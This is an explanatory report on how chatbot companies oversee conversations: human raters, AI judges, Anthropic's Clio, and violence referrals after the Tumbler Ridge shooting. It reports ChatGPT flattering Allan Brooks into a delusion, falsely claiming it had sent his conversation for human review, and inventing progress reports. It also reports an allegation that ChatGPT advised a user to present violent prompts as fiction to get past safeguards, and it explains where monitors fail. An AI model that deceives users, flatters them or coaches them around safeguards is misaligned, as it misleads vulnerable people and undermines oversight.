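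Wang and colleagues suggest that workers make less effort when they think a conversation is beyond repair. Pay may also contribute, because workers received a fixed amount for each of these chats and so earned no more for a long conversation with an angry customer than for a short one.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates the harm of late handoffs. The matched chats began with similar problems and moods, but every customer in the bottom row of the table later became frustrated, while only some of the matched customers did. Frustrated people tend to give low ratings whoever serves them. A company could measure the effect of handoff timing more reliably by randomly assigning customers to different timings, for example half at the first sign of annoyance and the rest at the usual point.

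By the same reasoning, the top row is more worrying, because the chats that the AI system finished alone should have been among the easiest, and customers still rated them much lower. Some of this may be due to 2024 technology, and a current model would probably write better replies. But a service that hands over only chats with obvious trouble would miss this dissatisfaction.

Bad experiences may also drive customers away from the chatbot for good. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research company Gartner, only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience (Gibson, 2026, *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*). People don't always do what they say in surveys, but a company that counts on a chatbot to reduce its staff's workload would need many of these customers to come back.

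### Companies that changed their minds

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of these were customer-service jobs the bank planned to replace with an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls that reached its staff.

Staff disagreed. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phone. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and said the bank would not be open about call volumes.

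In August the bank reversed the decision. It told the news site Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the 45 roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving within the bank and leaving with a payment.

The bank has not published the call figures, so it is impossible to tell whether the voice bot performed badly or demand grew for other reasons. Either way, the number of calls a bot answers is a poor basis for cutting staff. If a customer gives up and calls again the next day, the first call still counts as answered. Taobao's measure, repeat contact about the same problem within seven days, would catch the second call.

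The Swedish payments company Klarna began hiring freelance customer-service agents after a longer trial of AI customer service, but otherwise kept its policy of not replacing employees who leave. Fortune (2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Information Age describes Klarna as having rehired some of the staff it had replaced.

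Support agents are also the people who notice the model's mistakes. Forty-five agents who made notes at the Airbnb rate would review about 500 cases a day. A company that lays them off because the chatbot is doing well loses much of its ability to notice when the chatbot gets worse, for example after a change in the company's refund policy.

### Who answers for a reply nobody checked

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week. But a page linked from the chatbot's reply explained that the airline did not give the discount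 after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

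The small-claims ruling against Air Canada does not bind other courts or specify what checks would have counted as reasonable care. A company that samples its chatbot's replies and corrects the faults would presumably have a better defence than Air Canada, which offered no information about how its chatbot worked. But Moffatt would have lost the same money even if the airline had made such checks, so a careful company may still do better to pay such claims than to contest them.

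Staff had two chances to limit the damage. Moffatt phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and asked how large the discount was. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying for it later or knew what the chatbot had promised. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and another employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and noted the fault so that the airline could update the chatbot. An update could protect later customers, but Moffatt still had to go to the tribunal for the refund.

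## Contractors and AI judges reading ordinary ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI pays people to read some ChatGPT conversations afterwards, though users mostly expect only software to answer them. In September 2026, Cox, of the news site 404 Media, revealed a programme known internally as Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real users' prompts and grade replies to them.

Cox had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the prompts. The contractors read ordinary conversations to improve ChatGPT's replies. This work is separate from OpenAI's review of users who threaten violence.

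### From a prompt to a reward signal

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. She then summarises what she thinks the user wants, and finally rates and criticises several replies that ChatGPT has generated.

The summary matters because a well-written reply can still fail to give the user what they wanted. Suppose a user writes, "My sister isn't speaking to me, help me text her." A contractor who has noted that the user wants a short message will rate a page of advice on family conflict poorly. If two contractors rate the same reply differently, their summaries may also show whether they disagreed about the reply or about what the user wanted.

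Under one guide, replies should be helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors correcting sycophancy, which had led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update, and anthropomorphism, as when ChatGPT writes about itself as if it were a person. These aims can conflict. One contractor may find "I'm so glad you told me" appropriately warm, while another may object that it presents ChatGPT as having feelings.

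OpenAI described the standard way to turn such ratings into training in 2022, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Raters rank several replies to the same prompt, and software splits each ranking into pairs, so four replies give six pairs. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give every reply a score *s* that predicts the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

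If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer each one. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. When a rater prefers the reply with the lower score, training raises that reply's score relative to the other's. After many comparisons, the reward model can score replies that nobody has read, and ChatGPT's training then favours the kinds of reply that score well. This lets a few hundred people influence replies to hundreds of millions of users.

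Contractors should be better judges of flattery than the users who supplied the thumbs-up data in April 2025, because ChatGPT isn't praising the contractors' own ideas. But *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that raters sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic reply to a correct one. Contractors who grade freshly generated replies also never find out whether those replies would have helped the user, who hasn't seen them.

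### What a contractor can learn about a user

The dashboard does not show usernames. OpenAI told Cox that before contractors see conversations, it also runs them through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, particularly in short texts. It can also remove so much that a contractor may be unable to tell what the user was asking.

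Even a good filter lets many details through at this scale. If OpenAI sent a million conversations to contractors, 100,000 of them contained an identifying detail and the filter caught 97% of those, contractors would still see 3,000. (These figures are invented.)

Contractors also see a "user memories summary" above some prompts. It describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and sometimes where in the world they live. The summary helps contractors judge replies, because ChatGPT can use memories in them. A contractor who doesn't know that a user is a vegetarian, for example, can't tell whether a recipe suits him. But the same context makes people easier to recognise. If a midwife on a small island who has twins asks how to leave her husband, a neighbour would know who she is even without a name or address.

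The instructions require contractors to escalate prompts that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. This may stop personal details from spreading further, but the contractor has already read them.

### What users know and what they can refuse

OpenAI discloses in a help page, *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, that authorised staff and outside service providers may see users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. The company says it logs all access and requires privacy training before granting it. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

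Users have several ways to keep conversations out of model improvement, each with exceptions.

| Choice | Effect | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off model improvement | OpenAI does not train on new conversations | Staff may still read them for the other three reasons, and rating a reply can release the conversation |
| Use a temporary chat | OpenAI does not use it to improve models | The company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and saving the chat makes it a regular one |
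| Delete a chat | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | OpenAI may keep it for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed the link to the account |
| Use a business account | OpenAI does not train on the content by default | The organisation can choose to share it |

The exception for deleted chats could matter for Project Lily. If OpenAI has already separated a conversation from the user's account to prepare it for review, deleting the chat may not prevent the review.

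The case against OpenAI is that few people know about this review. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users don't realise humans read their chats. Some of the prompts ask ChatGPT to keep the content secret. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human readers, and pointed to a help page only after publication.

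A user who looks for this information may also find the wrong page. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI explains that ChatGPT improves by training on people's conversations and how to opt out, but does not mention that people may read them. Someone could read that page carefully, leave the setting on and still believe that only software processes their conversations. A sentence about human review next to the setting would solve most of this problem, though more users might then switch the setting off.

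In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which an EU banking authority had given an accounting firm people's comments, labelled with codes instead of names. Constantin explains that, under the ruling, the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on what that organisation knows. OpenAI is therefore not excused from this duty if a contractor cannot identify who wrote a prompt. The court did not decide whether a help page is sufficient notice from a chatbot company.

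Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in a US court. Such a lawsuit needs a judge's approval to proceed on behalf of a larger group. The users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent.

OpenAI may respond to the new complaint as it did in an earlier privacy case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the plaintiff had accepted terms saying that prompts may go to third parties. That argument is weaker against the new complaint, because a user may well take "third parties" to mean companies that store the data, not people who read and grade conversations.

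### Human readers at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's competitors also use human readers. Constantin reports that Anthropic confirmed people review conversations to improve its models, but only for users who have turned on the setting that allows it. Anthropic says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Under its 2025 privacy notice, Google could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user had deleted their Gemini history.

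Meta gives some contractors more access. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information contractors see when they help improve training data. But on projects to personalise its AI, contractors may see "certain personal information" in line with Meta's published policies. As with OpenAI's memory summaries, reviewers can't judge whether a reply suits a particular person without knowing something about that person.

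### AI judges that look for unknown failures

Contractors can rate replies against a guide, but they see only a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, and the guide covers faults OpenAI already knows about. Sheahan describes how OpenAI used AI judges to search for unknown faults in millions of past conversations, in several languages, from users whose settings allowed it.

The search has three steps:

1. A judge looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
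2. It works out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. It quotes evidence from the conversation and can rate the severity from 0 to 7.
3. Other software groups the diagnoses so that staff can see which faults recur.

The second step is necessary because people also get upset for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. One user grew anxious while waiting for a girl to reply, but his mood was only a clue to the problem. The judge found that ChatGPT had been giving him step-by-step help in making her cry, so she was the person most in need of protection.

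Other cases show why a test before release might miss such faults. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, in words that could mean either some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT assumed entire rows and wrote code with no backup, and the user lost all the data. Nobody could have been sure from the reply alone that the assumption was wrong. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row. Each message was acceptable by itself, so a contractor who rated only one would probably have let it pass.

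In one of OpenAI's two checks on the method, the judges compared conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without knowing what differences to expect. They found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better. These findings matched users' complaints and OpenAI's own tests. That is reassuring, but it shows only that the judges can find differences people already knew about.

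Second, human experts labelled a test set of harmless and faulty replies. Sheahan compared the judges with these labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge needs both high precision and high recall to score well. One with 90% precision and 10% recall scores only 0.18. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closer to the experts'. Judges should therefore improve as models do.

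The test set contained a larger share of faulty replies than real traffic does, so precision would be lower on real traffic. A judge that catches 80% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones has a precision of 94% if half the conversations are faulty, but only 14% if 1% are. Grouping flagged conversations helps because staff can review a few from each group instead of all of them.

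Starting with mood has a more serious weakness, because sycophancy often makes people feel better, at least for a while. If ChatGPT has convinced a user that his invention will change the world, he may be happier in every message, and a search for worsening mood would miss him until he was disappointed.

### Whether users know something the models don't

OpenAI's judges rely on users' reactions, but researchers have disagreed about how useful those reactions are. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by asking models to correct faulty answers with and without feedback.

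The researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of error in them, producing 2,000 flawed answers. One kind of error was leaving out something crucial, such as the condition in a database command that limits deletion to inactive accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the flawed answers, with and without simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases from real conversations in which the user had objected to a reply.

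They also had a strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so the judge should always have chosen the one made with feedback.

| Source of the faulty answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
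|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every setting, which is unsurprising for the planted errors because the feedback contained the solution. In a smaller test on 400 answers, the researchers told the models only that something was wrong. Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5% of the answers, up from 49.2%. Gemini improved from 86.3% to 89.7%, a difference of about 14 answers that could be due to chance.

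The AI judge often missed the correction or preferred the revision that still contained the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback more often changed the style, and that the judge favoured such changes. It also did worst on errors that a similarly capable model couldn't fix without feedback. A company that uses a judge like this to decide whether user feedback improves its chatbot may wrongly conclude that the feedback is useless.

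The study's title still overstates its findings. Gemini fixed most of the planted errors unaided, and the strong judge usually recognised the corrections that the weaker Qwen made only after feedback. The results from real conversations are also shaky. Software decided whether each revision had solved the user's problem, and when people checked 63 of those decisions, agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

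Feedback from real users also needs sorting, because some objections reflect personal preferences rather than faults that OpenAI should train away. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. A model classified only 48% of users' objections as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

Together, the study and the Excel case give a good reason to show AI judges the user's next message. The study also suggests that contractors could read conversations in which a user objected but a judge found nothing wrong, since the judge may have missed the same error as the chatbot.

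### Clio and patterns without transcripts

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain, Handa et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to let staff study conversations without normally reading them. Anthropic's model Claude first summarises each conversation, for instance by its topic and what the user asked for. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The system hides groups below a minimum size, and Claude checks the descriptions for any private details that remain. Analysts then browse the groups, from broad subjects such as programming down to narrow ones.

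The researchers tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, so Clio is probably less accurate on them.

Clio can reveal misuse that is hard to see in a single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that were producing search engine spam with similar prompts, which looked harmless individually but stood out as a group. In such investigations, authorised staff can trace a group back to accounts, so the privacy protection is not absolute.

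The company also compared Clio's groups with the output of its safety classifiers. The classifiers had sometimes missed harmful content when users asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and fights in Dungeons & Dragons. Clio can therefore reveal harmful content that the classifiers miss and that never reaches a review queue.

OpenAI's AI judges quote from the conversation, so staff can check a judge's diagnosis, but they have to see private text to do it. An analyst using Clio usually sees only a description and may not notice if Claude has misunderstood the conversations behind it. Clio's minimum group size also hides cases that affect only one person or a handful of people. Clio is therefore better suited to learning how thousands of people use a chatbot than to finding one user in trouble.

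### Allan Brooks's conversation

One such user was Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of delusions. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could endanger the internet. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript of more than a million words and analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

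Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published two months before the conversation began, as part of research on emotional use of ChatGPT. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique. OpenAI thus had tools that could have identified the conversation while it was under way, although the company was not yet searching for psychological distress.

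It is easier to find a problem in a transcript when the outcome is known, and a high rate of flags proves little unless ordinary conversations have a much lower one. But a company could wait for several flags in a conversation before acting. If a classifier wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary replies and its errors were independent, the chance that it would flag at least 10 of 20 replies in a harmless conversation would be about seven in a million. Errors within one conversation are not really independent, since a user writing a fantasy story with ChatGPT might trigger the classifier every time. Even so, a person could review the conversations with the most persistent flags, which would be a far shorter queue than one for individual messages.

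A reviewer might not have recognized from Brooks's mood that something was wrong, because he was excited by his discovery for much of the three weeks and became distressed mainly when he began to doubt it. He finally described his ideas to Google's Gemini, which responded that they were very unlikely to be true.

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it repeatedly told him that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for human review. This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no means of starting such a review. Sheahan's judges later found a milder version of the same fault in a conversation where ChatGPT promised to work in the background and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

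A false promise of review can do more harm than a refusal, because a user who thinks he has reported a danger may not try anything else. Brooks did contact OpenAI's support team, and received several automated messages before he reached a person. Adler recommends that companies make sure their chatbots describe their own abilities honestly. OpenAI could also make the promise true by letting ChatGPT place a conversation in a review queue when the user asks, though it would need enough people to read the queue.

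## ChatGPT conversations flagged for violence and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence, but not yet for delusions like Allan Brooks's. That June, its software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. Staff reviewed her conversations and banned the account, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

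### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI released *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) in April, as victims' families began to sue. The document explains how the company handles users who may be planning violence.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Question | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software, including classifiers and reasoning models | Might this conversation break the rules or point to harm? | A flag or no action |
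| First review | A trained reviewer, who reads the surrounding conversation and considers the user's behaviour over time | Did the user break the rules, and might they carry out an act of violence? | Dismissal, a ban or a deeper investigation |
| Deeper investigation | Staff using structured criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | How serious is the risk? | A referral or no referral |
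| Referral | OpenAI names no decision-maker | Is there an imminent and credible risk of harm to others? | OpenAI notifies the police |

Reviewers need the context because the same words can mean different things. "I'm going to kill my brother" is probably harmless after a complaint about a borrowed car, but alarming after a week of questions about guns.

OpenAI can ban a user once it establishes that they broke its rules, but to refer them to police, it has to predict what they will do. In most cases of violent content, the user learns that OpenAI has noticed them, but their family, school and local police do not.

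### The events from June 2025 to February 2026

Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some saw them as warnings of a real attack and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

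OpenAI banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another, and the company's system for finding banned users who come back did not detect her. The Decoder reports that she had also allegedly staged a virtual attack on a mall in Roblox, an online gaming platform.

On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and reported it to the police too.

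### Conflicting accounts of the decision

OpenAI gave its account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a referral, and had not found credible and imminent planning. O'Leary did not mention any disagreement among staff in the letter.

The victims' lawyers give a different account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on 30 complaints from people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the RCMP, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them.

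| Question | OpenAI | Wall Street Journal, according to The Decoder | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the software flag? | A violation of its usage policy | Scenarios of gun violence | "Gun violence activity and planning" |
| What did staff conclude? | They did not identify credible and imminent planning | Some wanted to call the police | Investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral |
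| Who decided? | Neither Lehane nor Altman was involved | Management | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Why was there no referral? | The case did not meet the threshold | OpenAI gave the newspaper the same reason | The company was protecting its reputation and value |

The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but do not know firsthand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim "absolutely false". He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations concerns affect these decisions.

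In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon rules out Lehane as the person who made the decision but does not say who did, or whether the investigators recommended a referral. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, has since alleged in a complaint that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice. No court has tested any of these claims.

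The newspaper's account of a divided staff is probably the most reliable of the three, because the newspaper is not a party to the lawsuits. But the division does not show who was right on the evidence available in June 2025, since some of the dozen staff members presumably read the same messages and came to opposite conclusions.

### Where the process failed

The software flagged the first account, and a reviewer took it seriously enough to prompt a ban and an internal debate. The failure came later, in the decision about whether to contact the police, and there are two competing explanations for it.

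OpenAI says staff applied the threshold and the case fell short. That could be true even though the user later killed eight people, because "imminent" usually means within hours or days and the attack was eight months away. If so, the rule was at fault for the failure to warn anyone. Even when a threat isn't imminent, the police can visit someone, talk to the family or ask about guns in the house.

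If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators thought the case met the threshold, and someone with other priorities overruled them. Rewording the rule would do little to prevent that. OpenAI would need to let its investigators refer cases themselves, or at least require anyone who overrules them to explain why in writing.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI failed to find the second account. Detection was partly at fault, because the software that flagged the first account should also have been checking the second. According to EconoTimes, Stacey alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards, and that it last messaged her on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

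OpenAI responded in a December motion that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. It also said that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any of the plaintiffs.

These figures support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT often resisted, though they don't show how many dangerous requests it answered. If about half of the 10,000 messages were hers, ChatGPT refused more than a third of her requests. Few ordinary users are likely to have had so many refusals, and software can count them without interpreting the conversation. The reported figures don't separate her two accounts, but if even a few hundred refusals came from the second, a simple count might have flagged it for human review.

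The ban may have made things worse in one respect, because it closed the account OpenAI knew about and left Van Rootselaar free to open another that it didn't. OpenAI could hardly have kept serving a user it had caught describing shootings. But when a company bans someone for violence and tells nobody, it loses track of that person and no one else knows to monitor them.

### The changed criteria

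O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible to account for users who may be dangerous even if they never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She wrote that under these rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI's threshold has hardly changed in wording and still requires an imminent and credible risk, but staff have changed what they accept as evidence. Someone who spends days writing about shooting people without naming a place or date might not have met the threshold before, but could now meet it because of the overall pattern of messages.

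O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI had begun to refine the criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The shooting was 16 days before the letter, so that work would have started before the shooting. If some of the new rules were already in force by then, staff could have applied them to accounts they had recently banned for violence, starting with the few cases they had disagreed about, which would have included Van Rootselaar's. A company that changes its threshold should probably always recheck earlier cases, because the people it decided not to report under the old rule may still be dangerous.

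Hindsight also makes it easy to say that one would now refer a user known to have killed eight people. A fairer test would use old cases whose outcomes the reviewers don't know. OpenAI could give 100 such cases to new reviewers, some using the old criteria and some the new, and compare how many they refer. Van Rootselaar's case would be useless because every reviewer would recognise it.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Those thresholds matter because reviewers cannot refer a conversation that the software never shows them, however flexible the referral criteria are.

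### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. If ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million of them.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out how little can be learned from the number. OpenAI did not give the figure for any earlier quarter, the countries involved, how many conversations it drew the cases from, or how many referrals led to an arrest. The new criteria would seem to have had a large effect if referrals rose from 50, but almost none if they rose from 190. Readers also can't tell how strict the reviewers are without knowing how many cases they investigated and did not refer.

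OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

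The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt, so the case does not yet prove that OpenAI prevented a murder. These dates put the start of his detention at around 20 June, before the quarter OpenAI reported on, so he was apparently not among the 200. The case also shows that a referral can have severe consequences for someone no court has convicted.

The lawyer also argues that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to have. A message such as "yes, tonight" is hard to interpret without the question before it, and the replies could show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested killing someone. The replies could also embarrass OpenAI, which is a good reason for the company to always include them.

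OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to any particular figures. The most useful data would be the number of accounts flagged, investigated and referred to the police, along with what the police found.

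OpenAI announced new limits on ChatGPT at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. The number of ended conversations could be the kind of count that was missing in Van Rootselaar's case, provided that repeated endings also lead a reviewer to check the account.

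### Anthropic's two referrals

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentary based on press reports, the consultant Brinsa (2026) describes two cases about six weeks apart.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a reporter he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September.

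In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so almost any referral threshold would have covered them. The cases give little idea of what Anthropic would do with someone like Van Rootselaar, who described scenarios. Anthropic called the first referral its safeguards process "working as intended", but more than three and a half days passed between the threat and the call. That is slow for a danger that staff consider imminent, especially when the threat is to their own colleagues.

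Brinsa does not object to either referral, but he criticizes Anthropic for publishing no threshold and for not explaining who decides, how fast, or what happens to conversations that fall short. OpenAI's April account is more complete, although it also omits who makes the final decision.

### What a lower threshold would cost

If a company reported more people after a massacre, almost none of the additional people would be dangerous, which limits how much the extra reports could achieve. In a hypothetical example, reviewers investigate 5,000 users in a year, ten of whom would go on to attack someone.

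| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Users referred to the police | 800 | 3,000 |
| Of these, future attackers | 5 | 8 |
| Of these, people who would not have attacked anyone | 795 | 2,992 |
| Future attackers not referred | 5 | 2 |

The lower threshold reaches three more attackers and about 2,200 more people who would have harmed no one, or roughly 730 for each attacker. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the police do. It may well be worth it to prevent a school shooting if two officers have a polite conversation at the door, but probably not if they arrive with guns drawn or a court locks people up for weeks. Companies that refer users in other countries to the police have little control over which happens.

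A referral doesn't always prevent an attack either. The police may visit, find nothing illegal and leave. Nobody knows whether they would have found a reason to act in Tumbler Ridge in the summer of 2025.

The best argument for a lower reporting threshold is that the police can combine information from several sources. OpenAI had only the conversations, Roblox had the simulated shooting, and teachers, relatives and doctors may each have noticed something else. A report that looks weak on its own may alarm an officer who already has a file on the same person, so a company should not consider only whether its own evidence proves a danger. But this works only if the police have time to check each report, which is less likely if they receive many weak ones.

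Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. To find 3,000 users to report, staff have to read the conversations of many more whom they decide not to report. In its dispute with the New York Times over access to ChatGPT logs, OpenAI assured users that "Your private conversations are yours". Many users, like the woman in Florida, may write to a chatbot as they would in a diary.

The third drawback of a stricter regime is that users who expect a visit from the police may stop mentioning violent thoughts. Some people have frightening thoughts of hurting others that they would never act on, and if they keep quiet, a chatbot can't help them by calmly suggesting a doctor. Determined attackers could also escape detection by disguising a plan as a novel or running a model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation.

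The size of this effect is unknown. To study it without anyone reading the chats, OpenAI could use software to count how often users mention violent thoughts before and after the company publicises its referrals. The result would be hard to interpret this autumn because the limits on discussing violence changed at about the same time.

In a worrying but vague case, a company could also contact a crisis service or a person the user has named in advance, rather than calling the police or telling nobody. OpenAI announced in April that adults would soon be able to choose such a trusted contact, though it described the feature as a source of support for the user. A trusted contact would do little to stop a user who plans to kill their own family.

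### The reviewers' workload

A lower threshold also needs more reviewers, and OpenAI seems to have had too few already. The tiny group that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages does so "too late to help", according to the headline of a Pulitzer Center article about them. A former reviewer, identified in the article as Sarah, compares the job to reading people's diaries for a living.

Judging a conversation in context takes far longer than judging a single message. At ten seconds each, Van Rootselaar's 10,000 messages would take about 28 hours to read. There would have been fewer messages in June 2025. A reviewer can also search for the worst passages, but must then know what to search for.

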